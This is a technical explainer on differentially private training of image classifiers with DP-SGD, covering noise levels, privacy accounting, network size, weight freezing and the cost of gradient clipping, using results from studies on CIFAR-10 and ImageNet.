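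To find where the rule stops working, Sander and colleagues varied σ and adjusted q to hold η at 0.95, where the rule gives ε = 8. The accountant's ε stayed close to 8 for σ above 2, but rose exponentially as σ fell below 2. The same happened with η = 0.13, where the rule gives ε = 1. They call this the privacy wall. They read the curves as showing that σ has to be at least 0.5 for any meaningful ε, and at least 2 for the rule to hold.

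The wall comes from the way sampling protects an image. Using the image in a step shifts the sum of clipped gradients by up to C, and the noise in that sum has standard deviation σC, so the shift is up to 1/σ standard deviations. At σ = 2.5 it is at most 0.4 standard deviations, so an attacker can't pick out the batches that held the image and can only notice a slight average shift over the whole run. At σ = 0.42 the shift can reach 2.4 standard deviations, and the attacker can start to recognise individual batches that held the image. Sampling then gives little protection, even though the image is absent from 99.9% of the batches.

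The Rényi cost of a step shows how abruptly this happens. At order λ = 2 the exact cost is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + q^2\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)\right).$$

When σ is large, $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$ is close to 1/σ², so the privacy loss is close to the q²/σ² used in the rule. When σ is small, the exponential makes the privacy loss much larger than q²/σ².

| σ | Shift from one use, in standard deviations | Exact cost of a step divided by the rule's (small q) |
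|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.42 | 2.4 | 51 |

The divergence starts sooner at higher orders, which matter more for small δ. The error grows gradually and becomes too large to ignore at roughly σ = 2.

Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, worked out the privacy loss at two extremes of noise. With very little noise, the loss is about the number of times the run used the image, divided by 2σ². This averages qS/(2σ²), and random sampling hardly reduces it. With a lot of noise, the loss depends on the image's chance of being in each batch, as in the rule, and averages q²S/(2σ²), which is q times the low-noise average. For the ImageNet recipe, 920 uses at σ = 2.5 give an average loss of 74 by the first formula and 0.94 by the second. Random sampling therefore makes the average loss 78 times smaller, but only if the noise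 hides which batches contained the image.

### Where the naive ImageNet runs sit

Kurakin and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs were on the wrong side of the wall. They used batches of 1,024 for about 12,500 steps, so q was only 0.0008 and each image was in about ten batches. The table compares the ε they reported at δ = 10⁻⁶ with the ε the rule would give.

| σ | η | ε by the rule | ε reported |
|---|---|---|---|
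| 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 4.6 |
| 0.42 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.28 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 71 |
| 0.028 | 2.3 | 22 | about 10⁷ |

The run with σ = 0.42 is just below the 0.5 mark. If sampling had given it full protection, its ε would have been about 1.1, a strict budget, but its actual ε was twelve times as high. The run had nearly three times as much noise as the De recipe (σ/B was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴) and weaker privacy.

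At σ = 0.028, the run is far past the wall, and using an image once shifts the sum by 36 standard deviations of the noise. The rule gives ε = 22 here, so this run would have had little privacy even without the wall.

Much of the reported ε of ten million probably comes from the accountant. In the low-noise limit of Dong and Özgür, each use of an image adds 1/(2σ²), or about 640, to its privacy loss. An average image, used ten times, would lose about 6,400, and roughly one image in a million would appear in 29 or more batches and lose over 18,000. Counting an image as present in all 12,500 steps gives eight million, which is close to the reported value. A tighter accountant would probably put ε in the tens of thousands, which would still provide no protection.

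Kurakin and colleagues also showed that ε can be reduced by increasing B and σ together while keeping the number of steps the same. The noise per weight does not change, so the accuracy should not change much. In one pair of runs, batches of 16,384 images gave 5.8% accuracy at ε = 220,000, while batches of about a million images, most of the dataset, gave 6.2% at ε = 72. The second run computed 64 times as many gradients.

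### Is the wall real?

The surge in ε could in principle be a weakness of the proofs, which a tighter accountant would remove.

Sander and colleagues think the effect is real, because differential privacy assumes that the attacker sees every update, and a weakly noised update reveals who was in the batch. They note that an owner might avoid the effect by publishing only the final network, which hides all the intermediate ones. Some proofs give a stronger privacy guarantee in this case, but so far they cover only convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, and training a deep network is not a convex problem.

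Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that strong privacy requires a minimum amount of noise, however much accounting improves. If training makes one pass through a shuffled dataset in M steps, an attacker who sees every update can do much better than guessing unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). With ImageNet and batches of 1,024, M is about 1,250 and the minimum σ is 0.26. Below that, some attack keeps both its false alarms and its misses at or below 28%, compared with 50% each for a coin toss. The minimum falls very slowly as M grows, and is still 0.19 with a million steps. The same limit holds for random sampling, up to a constant factor.

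This result covers a single pass, and real runs make tens or hundreds of passes, which can only weaken privacy. However, the proven minimum is well below 2. It rules out σ = 0.028 but not σ = 0.28 or σ = 0.42. Between about 0.3 and 2, the evidence for the wall comes from the accountants' calculations, not this theorem. Ertan and van Dijk also stress that the limit comes from the assumed attacker, and a weaker attacker might allow less noise.

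Drawing the batches differently helps only slightly. Under the usual scheme, some images happen to be in far more batches than others, which pushes up ε. Dong and Özgür studied a scheme that uses every image the same number of times, in randomly chosen steps. They proved that, among schemes that draw each image's batches independently of the other images', it is the best possible when noise is very low or very high. In more than 60 realistic configurations, it reduced the necessary σ by at most 9.6%. The gains were in the low-noise settings, so the scheme would not do much for ImageNet, where σ is already 2.5.

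### Trading steps against noise

Above the wall, a fixed budget allows either many noisy steps or fewer, less noisy ones. Under the rule, halving the batch size in the ImageNet recipe halves η if nothing else changes. ε falls to about 3.9, but the noise per weight doubles. Returning to ε ≈ 8 then requires changing the noise or the number of steps. The table shows these options, along with doubling the batch instead.

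| Change | B | σ | S | σ/B | Image gradients to compute | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,384 | 2.5 | 72,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 billion | ε ≈ 8 |
| Halve B, four times the steps | 8,192 | 2.5 | 288,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 billion | ε ≈ 8 |
| Halve B and σ | 8,192 | 1.25 | 72,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 billion | over 8 (past the wall) |
| Double B, a quarter of the steps | 32,768 | 2.5 | 18,000 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 billion | ε ≈ 8 |

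The second option doubles both the noise and the computation. The third keeps the noise the same and halves the computation, but exceeds the privacy budget. The last row halves both the noise and the computation, but the network gets only a quarter as many updates.

The best trade between noise and number of steps depends on the task. Sander and colleagues simulated several such trades on ImageNet, using small batches to save compute. Compared with 72,000 steps, 18,000 steps raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while 9,000 lowered it by 6.2 and 288,000 lowered it by 1.9. They then ran the best setting, 18,000 steps, at full scale, and it reached 39.2%, against 36.1% for 72,000 steps. CIFAR-10 needs far fewer steps. With batches of 4,096 at ε = 8, De and colleagues found the best accuracy at σ ≈ 3 and about 2,500 steps, and accuracy fell when they moved away from that setting in either direction.

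Even the best ImageNet run takes seven times as many steps as the CIFAR-10 run. If 2,500 steps were enough to learn ImageNet, the noise per weight could be 26 times smaller than on CIFAR-10 at the same η. The extra steps cancel much of the advantage that ImageNet gets from its size.

Stopping early to reduce the noise does not help much either. Kurakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch at ε = 10 with batches of 4,096, and adjusted σ so that every run used the same budget. Ten passes through the data gave 12.0% accuracy, 40 passes gave 19.0% and 70 gave 20.6%. Accuracy rose with longer training despite the extra noise, but the gains were shrinking.

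A stricter budget means more noise in each step and fewer training steps. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, De and colleagues' best settings were σ = 10 and 875 steps. Each step had more than three times as much noise as at ε = 8, and there were about a third as many steps.

Most good recipes have σ between 2 and 4. Below 2, ε rises steeply, and above 4, halving both B and σ usually halves the computation and changes ε very little. The best CIFAR-10 network of De and colleagues is an exception, with σ = 9.4 and batches of 16,384. Its noise per weight was about a fifth lower than in the recipe with batches of 4,096, partly because it ran for fewer steps, but it processed more than three times as many images. On ImageNet they chose σ to keep the number of steps within their computing budget, so a different σ might give accuracy above 32.4%.

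### More images buy privacy and accuracy

With B, σ and S fixed, doubling the number of images N halves q and therefore η. Each image appears in half as many batches, while the noise and the amount of computation stay the same.

Sander and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a WRN-16-4 on different amounts of the training set, always with B = 4,096, σ = 3 and S = 2,500. Increasing the data from 5,000 images to all 50,000 reduced ε from 150.3 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 59.9% to 74.0%.

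ε fell by more than a factor of ten because of the η² term. With 5,000 images, each image was in 82% of the batches and η was 9.7, so η² added 93 to ε. With 50,000 images, η² was less than 1 and the other term made up most of ε. Beyond that, each doubling of the data roughly halves ε.

The higher accuracy has a separate cause. Both runs added the same noise to every weight and computed the same number of gradients. Features that the images have in common push the weights in the same direction, and these pushes add up regardless of how many different images the gradients come from. In Sander and colleagues' terms, Nη stays constant, so the network can extract about the same amount of information from the data, and a larger dataset makes that information richer.

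The ImageNet version of the experiment, in Sander and colleagues' appendix, used σ = 2.5, batches of 16,384 and 72,000 steps. Doubling the data from 0.6 million to 1.2 million images lowered ε from 17.98 to 8.00, close to the 18.06 and 8.26 given by the rule, but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the 14-point gain took a little more than three doublings, or about 4 points per doubling.

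Someone with more data could also keep ε at 8 and add less noise, because σ/B is proportional to 1/N when η and S are fixed. Twice as many images would allow half the noise per weight.

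## Is the noise worse for larger networks?

At the same privacy budget, a larger network receives more total noise because DP-SGD adds the same amount to every weight. Many researchers therefore expected small networks to do better under private training, and the first ImageNet experiments supported this. But with better training recipes, larger networks are often more accurate, and the total amount of noise predicts accuracy poorly.

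### The length of the noise

The noise in one step is a vector with d independent coordinates. After division by the batch size, each has standard deviation σC/B. The expected square of the vector's length is the sum of d equal variances, dσ²C²/B², so its length is about

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

The length barely varies from one draw to the next. For a network with 10 million weights, it varies by about 0.02%.

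The average clipped gradient is never longer than C, however large the network is, because clipping limits each image's gradient to length C and an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them. It reaches C only if every image's gradient points the same way. In the toy example with two weights and three images, the average clipped gradient had length 0.46 and the expected noise length was 0.47.

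A network with four times as many weights gets noise with twice the norm, while the limit on its gradient's norm stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues say this is why larger networks can do worse under DP-SGD. De and colleagues list several other groups who made the same argument, some of whom then designed small networks specifically for private training.

The table lists noise lengths for six published runs, in units of C. The weight counts are those of the standard architectures. The last column gives the length of the average of all the noise vectors in the run.

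| Run | Weights | σ | B | Steps | Accuracy | Noise length per step | Noise averaged over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, ε = 13.2 | 11.7 million | 0.42 | 1,024 | 12,500 | 6.9% | 1.4 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, ε ≈ 10⁷ | 11.7 million | 0.028 | 1,024 | 12,500 | 45.7% | 0.09 | 0.0008 |
| WRN-16-4, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 2.7 million | 3 | 4,096 | 2,468 | 79.5% | 1.2 | 0.024 |
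| WRN-40-4, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 8.9 million | 9.4 | 16,384 | 2,000 | 81.4% | 1.7 | 0.038 |
| NF-ResNet-50, ImageNet, ε = 8 | 25.6 million | 2.5 | 16,384 | 71,589 | 32.4% | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| NF-ResNet-50, ImageNet, ε = 8 (best run) | 25.6 million | 2.5 | 32,768 | 18,000 | 39.2% | 0.4 | 0.003 |

In three of the runs, the noise vector at each step was longer than the longest possible gradient. Two of these runs trained the CIFAR-10 networks, which reached about 80% accuracy. The most accurate network in the table also had the longest noise vector.

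### Why long noise can do little harm

In a space with millions of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. For the WRN-16-4, the noise had length 1.2, but its component along the gradient had a standard deviation of only σ/B, or 0.0007, so nearly all of the noise moved the weights perpendicular to the gradient. If the averaged clipped gradient had length 0.1, the noise would typically change the step in the gradient's direction by less than 1%.

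These sideways pushes also partly cancel. Averaged over a run of S steps, the noise is √S times shorter than in a single step, while any part of the gradient that keeps the same direction does not shrink. Substituting the signal-to-noise ratio η gives

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{d}}{B\sqrt{S}} \;=\; \frac{C\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{2}\,N}.$$

At a fixed η, this average depends on the number of weights and the number of images, but not on the batch size or the number of steps. The two NF-ResNet-50 runs therefore have the same value in the last column, although one had half as much noise per step. The value for the WRN-16-4 is about eight times larger because ImageNet has 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, which more than offsets the NF-ResNet-50's three times larger √d. By this measure, network size does not explain why accuracy falls more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

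The average is only a rough guide, because the useful direction changes as the network learns. Sideways noise can also raise the loss before later noise cancels it. How much it does so depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a low point. With learning rate α and curvatures $h_1, \dots, h_d$ in d perpendicular directions, the noise from one step raises the loss on average by about

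$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^2 (h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_d).$$

If the loss has the same curvature in every direction, the damage is proportional to the number of weights, d. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, the noise in those directions does almost no damage. For example, adding 999,999 weights that have no effect on the output to a network with one useful weight makes the noise vector a thousand times longer but doesn't change the accuracy.

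In the formula, the learning rate α multiplies the gradient and the noise equally, but the damage grows with α² and the progress only with α. Lower learning rates therefore suit noisier runs, although they slow progress. De and colleagues' best settings for CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, with a learning rate of 2 at ε = 4 and below and 4 at ε = 6 and 8.

The number of steps can matter far more than the length of the noise. Kurakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for ten passes through ImageNet with different batch sizes, scaling σ in proportion to keep the noise's length at about 0.009. Accuracy fell from 56% with batches of 1,024 to 35.5% with 4,096, 5.8% with 16,384 and 1.6% with 65,536. With batches of about a million images, it was 0.14%, barely above chance, because ten passes amounted to only 12 steps.

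### The worst case

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved limits that hold for every private algorithm, not only DP-SGD. They studied convex (single-valley) problems and assumed that no record's gradient is longer than some limit G, which is what clipping enforces, and that the weights stay inside a region of width R. For small δ, any (ε, δ)-private algorithm then has problems on which its average training loss is worse than the best possible by roughly

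$$\frac{G R \sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon N}.$$

They also gave algorithms that come close to this limit. The √d cannot be removed in general, and the lower bounds apply even to simple losses, such as linear and quadratic functions.

To see where the √d comes from, suppose each record is a person's answers to d unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each weight has to store the more common answer to one question. Removing one person changes all d totals, so the noise needed on each total to hide that person grows with √d. The stored answers are reliable only if the number of records, N, is well above √d/ε.

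At ε = 8, the factor √d/(εN) is about 0.004 for the WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.0005 for the NF-ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the extra images again outweigh the larger network. However, the bound also includes R, which is probably larger for a network that learns a thousand classes, and nobody has a useful value for it. Training a deep network is also not a convex problem. The theorem shows that some learning tasks become harder in proportion to √d, but not that image classification is one of them.

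### When size stops mattering

The survey example is hard because the questions are unrelated, so the useful information is spread across all d dimensions. But the gradients of a real network may lie mostly in a small part of the space. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) turns this idea into a condition for convex problems.

The usual theory describes the gradients with one number, their maximum length G. A newer condition, restricted Lipschitz continuity, uses a list of numbers $G_k$. For each k, $G_k$ is the maximum length of the part of the gradient that lies outside the best k-dimensional subspace, meaning the k perpendicular directions that make this maximum smallest. If $G_k$ falls faster than 1/√k as k grows, the upper bound on the extra loss no longer grows with d. Noise still enters every direction, but it has little effect on the loss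 outside the subspace that contains most of the gradient.

The gradients have to meet this condition throughout training, which isn't automatic in a large network. There is some evidence that gradients are concentrated in image networks. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* reports that, in measurements made without privacy, 10% of the weights accounted for 86.4% of the squared length of the gradient.

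Concentration may also differ between kinds of network. Kurakin and colleagues noted that larger language models tend to do better in private fine-tuning, whereas earlier studies of image networks found the opposite. They suggested that fine-tuning a language model might take place in a lower-dimensional subspace, but did not test this.

### ResNet-18 against ResNet-50

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same ten-pass recipe as their ResNet-18. ResNet-50 has 2.2 times as many weights, so its noise vector is about 1.5 times as long.

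| ε | Noise length, ResNet-18 | Noise length, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 13.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 71 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| about 10⁷ | 0.09 | 0.14 | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| 10⁹ | 0.009 | 0.014 | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| No privacy | 0 | 0 | 58.7% | 62.1% |

The smaller network was more accurate than ResNet-50 whenever the noise was substantial. At ε = 4.6, its accuracy was about one and a half times as high. Once the noise was almost gone, ResNet-50 led by 3.4 points, the same as in ordinary training.

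The comparison is fair, but at the three lowest values of ε it only shows which network fails less badly with small batches and 12,500 steps. ResNet-50 is also deeper and uses a different kind of block, so its size may not be the only cause of the difference.

The same group ran a more detailed test on CIFAR-10 with seven simple convolutional networks. They varied the number of channels, layers per block and blocks, and averaged three runs. Without privacy, the more complex networks were more accurate. The gap narrowed as they added noise, and at strict budgets the simplest network was the most accurate when they varied the channels or the layers per block. They do not report the same reversal for the number of blocks.

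These runs used batches of only 500. At ε = 1.2 each weight received noise of 0.007 per step for 10,000 steps, compared with 0.0024 for 875 steps in De and colleagues' recipe at ε = 1. The advantage of small networks may therefore be partly specific to noisy recipes.

### WRN-16-4 against WRN-40-4

De and colleagues at first found the same thing. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell when they made their network deeper than 16 layers. To find out why, they trained Wide ResNets with 16 to 100 layers, all with σ = 2 and batches of 4,096, and tracked accuracy until each run reached ε = 64. This loose privacy budget let them observe training for longer.

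The deeper networks learned more slowly, which De and colleagues attribute to the noise, but some overtook the 16-layer network late in the run. A strict privacy budget ends training before this can happen.

Then they changed their data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. They averaged the gradients of 16 copies before clipping, so each image still counted only once for privacy. With this change, the deeper networks learned so much faster that the WRN-40-4 clearly beat the WRN-16-4 at ε = 8. A single random copy did not have this effect. Because σ and the batch size were the same for every depth, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of size than comparing each network's best recipe.

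The final results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. The two networks had identical noise per weight at every budget up to ε = 6, and their step counts differed by less than 10%.

| ε | Noise length, WRN-16-4 | Noise length, WRN-40-4 | Accuracy gain from the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.3 | −0.4 points |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | +1.6 |
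| 6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | +1.8 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | +1.9 |

The larger network, WRN-40-4, did better at every budget except ε = 1, despite a noise vector up to 1.8 times as long. At ε = 1 it trailed by less than the spread between repeated runs (0.6 points), so the two networks are effectively tied. WRN-40-4 also trained with batches four times as large and 32 copies of each image instead of 16, so not all of its gain comes from size. Still, the gain grows steadily as the budget loosens, as expected if deeper networks need more training before they outperform shallower ones.

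Larger networks also did better in De and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which start from a network already trained on public images. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 with about 36.5 million weights reached almost 95% accuracy at ε = 1, even though the norm of its noise was nearly eight times the clipping norm. De and colleagues note that the larger networks were already better before private training, so this advantage came partly from better starting weights. Some of these experiments trained only the last layer, which has the same number of weights in a 50-layer and a 200-layer network of the same family, so the noise was no larger for the larger network.

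No one has run a comparably clean test of network size on ImageNet with a modern recipe. The two best results, 39.2% and 38.1%, come from networks of very different sizes, but also from different optimisers.

### Training fewer weights

The simplest way to shorten the noise vector is to freeze some of the weights. Kurakin and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 first trained on public photographs of places. At ε = 10, privately training the whole network gave 37.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and freezing the first three of its four groups of layers raised this to 40.7%. Training only the final layer gave 36.9%, since that leaves the network little room to adapt. Freezing the first three groups shortens the noise vector by only about 13%, because most of the weights are in the fourth.

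In 2021, Da Yu and colleagues, and separately Yingxue Zhou and colleagues, also used public images to find a small subspace that contains most of the gradient, then projected the private gradients onto it. Both methods rely on public images that resemble the private ones.

*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (June 2026) proposes a method that needs no public data, called TP-TopK. It works in two phases:

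1. Train all d weights with DP-SGD for a while.
2. Give each weight a score, which is the average of its squared noisy gradients minus the known variance of the noise. This estimates how large its true gradient is.
3. Keep the k weights with the highest scores and freeze the rest.
4. Continue DP-SGD on those k weights. Each image's gradient loses its other coordinates before clipping, and the noise goes only to the k weights.

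Choosing the weights uses no extra privacy budget, because the scores are computed only from gradients that already contain noise. The privacy accounting must still include both training phases. In a test at ε = 3, the best split gave the first phase 30% of both the training time and the privacy budget.

Freezing weights loses part of the gradient but removes the noise from the frozen weights. If G is the clipped gradient averaged over the whole dataset, freezing reduces the error of a single step when

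$$\lVert \text{frozen part of } G \rVert^2 \;<\; (d-k)\left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^2 .$$

Training a random subset of the weights removes, on average, the same share of the squared gradient as of the squared noise, so by this condition it helps whenever the noise vector is longer than G. But in that case the condition also favours freezing every weight, because making no update produces a smaller error than taking the noisy step, even though the network would then learn nothing. The condition covers only one step and leaves out the way noise cancels over many steps, so it can't be used to decide how many weights to train.

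The experiments on CIFAR-10 compared three versions, each averaged over three runs.

| ε | All weights | Random subset | TP-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

TP-TopK gained 9.2, 10.3 and 4.4 points over ordinary DP-SGD, but a random subset of weights achieved most of that gain. Choosing the weights carefully added only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

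Shorter noise probably doesn't explain the rest. In a single-run test at ε = 8, the random version scored 72.4% when it kept training 80% of the weights and 71.9% when it kept training 20%. Training 80% of the weights instead of all of them shortens the noise by only 11%, yet accuracy was about 4 points higher than the ordinary baseline. Dropping from 80% to 20% halves the noise but did not improve accuracy. Some other difference between the two-phase method and the baseline probably accounts for much of the gain.

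The baseline is also weak. At ε = 8, even TP-TopK is almost 7 points below the 79.5% that De and colleagues got with a WRN-16-4. But at ε = 1, its 64.4% beats both De and colleagues' 56.8% and Tramèr and Boneh's 60.3%. That would be a notable result for training from scratch if others can reproduce it. However, the paper does not name the network, reports different gains in its text and its table for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and does not test on ImageNet.

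The paper includes a medical task, detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina at ε = 8. Ordinary DP-SGD detected only 4% of the diseased eyes, TP-TopK 52%, and a non-private network 61%. Part of TP-TopK's improvement over DP-SGD could reflect a different balance between missed cases and false alarms. But the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on that balance, also rose from 61.4 to 68.2, compared with 71.3 without privacy.

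### Adding the noise only once

Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, avoid noisy training steps by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Its first part turns each private image into a short list of numbers and clips the list's norm to a fixed maximum. The method averages these lists and adds Gaussian noise to the average once. The second part of the hypernetwork turns this noisy average into a full set of weights.

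The size of the noise vector therefore depends on the length of the list, not on the number of weights. Producing the weights from the noisy average is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget. However, the hypernetwork must first learn to turn datasets into weights by training on a large collection of public datasets.

The paper compares the method with DP-SGD on a simple problem, linear regression with d unknown coefficients. It proves that the expected squared error of DP-SGD is at least of the order of

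$$\frac{d}{N} + \min\left\{\frac{d^3\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2N^2},\; 1\right\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error from estimating d numbers from N examples. The second comes from the privacy noise and grows very quickly with d. The hypernetwork's noise term contains k³ in place of d³, where k is the length of the list, but the hypernetwork also has an error from the information that a short list leaves out. This error is small if the later coefficients matter less and less. In that case, for N between about d and d^1.5, the hypernetwork's total error shrinks towards zero as d grows, provided it has enough public datasets, while the error of DP-SGD does not.

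The lower bound applies only to DP-SGD that uses the full dataset at every step and a clipping norm C at least proportional to d. That choice of C contributes two of the three factors of d, because the noise variance grows with C². A typical gradient in this problem is only about √d long, at least at the start of training, so a smaller clipping norm might do better than the bound. The bound also does not directly apply to deep networks, whose gradients behave very differently from those of linear regression.

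The experiment's setup favoured the method. Nishikawa and colleagues adapted an image generator, pre-trained on ImageNet, to small private sets of 128 similar images from CIFAR-10. They used half of CIFAR-10 as the public data, so the public and private images came from the same source. The quality of the generated images stayed almost constant down to about ε = 1, while DP-SGD got much worse at ε = 16 and below. With only 128 images, the noise in DP-SGD is very large relative to the signal, which left a lot of room for improvement. They did not test image classification or a private dataset close to the size of ImageNet.

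## What does gradient clipping cost?

Clipping reduces accuracy because the average of the clipped gradients can point in a different direction from the true gradient. This bias pushes the weights the same way step after step, so it does not cancel over a long run. Noise adds only variance, which partly cancels. On ImageNet, however, noise causes most of the accuracy loss, at least in the runs that measure the two effects separately.

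### How clipping reverses a gradient

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with a single weight x and three records, −3, −3 and 9. The loss on a record with value a is ½(x − a)², so its gradient is x − a, and the best x is the average of the records, 1.

At x = 0 the three gradients are 3, 3 and −9. Their average is −1, so ordinary training raises x towards 1. Clipping with C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, which average +1/3, so x moves down, away from the best value. This happens even without noise and with the whole dataset in the batch.

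The weight falls until the clipped gradients cancel at x = −2.5, where they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Training stops there even though the true gradient is −3.5. A larger C moves the stopping point closer to the correct value of 1. It is −2 at C = 2, −1 at C = 4, and exactly 1 at C = 8. But raising C from 1 to 8 also makes the noise eight times larger.

Clipping can also stall training. With two records, −3 and 3, the best x is 0. At C = 1, the clipped gradients are +1 and −1 for every x between −2 and 2, so they cancel and x can stay anywhere in that range.

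### The trade-off in choosing C

De and colleagues use a version of the DP-SGD update that makes the effect of C easier to see. They divide the clipped gradients and the noise by C:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \alpha\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{1}{C}\, g_i \cdot \min\!\left\{1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\} + \frac{\sigma}{B}\,\xi\right).$$

The noise term no longer contains C, so C affects only the signal. The table shows this for the earlier toy batch, whose three gradients had lengths 5, 0.5 and 2. With σ = 1, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 1 per coordinate in every row.

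| C | Sum of clipped gradients, divided by C | Length | Angle from the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (0.014, 0.088) | 0.09 | 0° |
| 5 | (0.14, 0.88) | 0.89 | 0° |
| 1 | (−0.7, 1.2) | 1.39 | 39° |
| 0.5 | (−1.0, 1.6) | 1.89 | 41° |
| 0.05 | (−1.0, 1.6) | 1.89 | 41° |

At C = 50 the signal points in the same direction as the true gradient, but it is only about a tenth the size of the noise. Lowering C makes the signal larger relative to the noise but turns it away from the true gradient. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, every image contributes a vector of length 1 after dividing by C, so lowering C further changes neither the signal's direction nor its size relative to the noise.

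Many values of the clipping norm C work equally well if the learning rate is adjusted to match. In the ordinary update, which does not divide by C, halving a small C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, so doubling the learning rate restores the original step. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the best settings kept the product of the learning rate and C constant. However, combining very high learning rates with very low C reduced accuracy and made training less stable.

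De and colleagues divided the update by the clipping norm C and found that the best learning rate for a WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 was the same for every C of 1 or less, so they fixed C = 1 in all their experiments. They conclude that reducing the variance from noise may matter more than reducing the bias from clipping.

In other results, accuracy appears far more sensitive to C. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, reproduced an ImageNet experiment in which a ResNet-18 reached 45% accuracy at the best C, 31% at twice that value and 0.1% at four times that value. Much of this sensitivity may come from the learning rate. Doubling C at a fixed learning rate can double the whole step, and De and colleagues warn that DP-SGD can appear sensitive to C if the learning rate isn't retuned.

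### A procedure for tuning C

Kurakin and colleagues recommend tuning C and the learning rate in four steps:

1. Find good settings without privacy, for example on a public dataset, and note the learning rate.
2. Keep that learning rate, set the noise multiplier σ to zero and try a range of clipping norms. Choose the smallest C at which accuracy stays close to the non-private level.
3. Fix that C, set σ to meet the privacy budget, and search for the best learning rate.
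4. Try a few more combinations close to the C and learning rate from the earlier steps.

Step 2 isolates the effect of clipping, because with σ = 0 clipping is the only difference from ordinary training. It uses the smallest acceptable C because the noise in step 3 is proportional to C. The test could slightly overstate the harm from clipping bias, since a small C at a fixed learning rate also shortens the steps and slows training. A higher learning rate would fix that part of the loss. The procedure itself is not differentially private.

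### What clipping alone costs on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the σ = 0 test on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 trained for ten passes. Accuracy was highest and roughly constant for C above 10, so they concluded that clipping no longer happens in that range. When they added noise, the best C was always below 10, so some clipping bias was worth accepting to reduce the noise.

Their runs at C = 1 with almost no noise (σ = 0.0000028) show roughly what clipping costs.

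| Network, ten passes | Ordinary training | C = 1, almost no noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 56.4% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 58.6% | 3.5 |

These losses are approximate. The ResNet-50's accuracy varied between 57.8% and 58.8% as the noise fell from tiny to negligible, so a difference of one percentage point means little.

Clipping may reduce accuracy more in longer training. With C = 1 and σ = 0.0028, which adds almost no noise, a ResNet-18 reached 61.7% after 40 passes, while ordinary training reached 67.5% after only 30. The private run used a learning rate that Kurakin and colleagues had tuned for ten passes, so better tuning might close part of this gap.

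Noise reduced accuracy far more than clipping did in the same set-up, by about 50 points for the ResNet-18 at σ = 0.42. The best ImageNet recipes add much less noise per step, so clipping could account for a larger share of the accuracy they lose. Clipping could also have a different effect in a noisy run, because a network that has learned little has different gradients from one that already classifies well.

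### Which gradients are long

Hard images tend to have longer gradients than easy ones. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient in the last layer is proportional to the prediction error, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network gives the right class a probability of 99% and one wrong class the remaining 1%, the error vector has length 0.014. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the length is 0.95, and over a thousand classes it is almost exactly 1. The full gradient also depends on the image's features and on the other layers, but the error can make it tens of times longer for a hard image than for an easy one.

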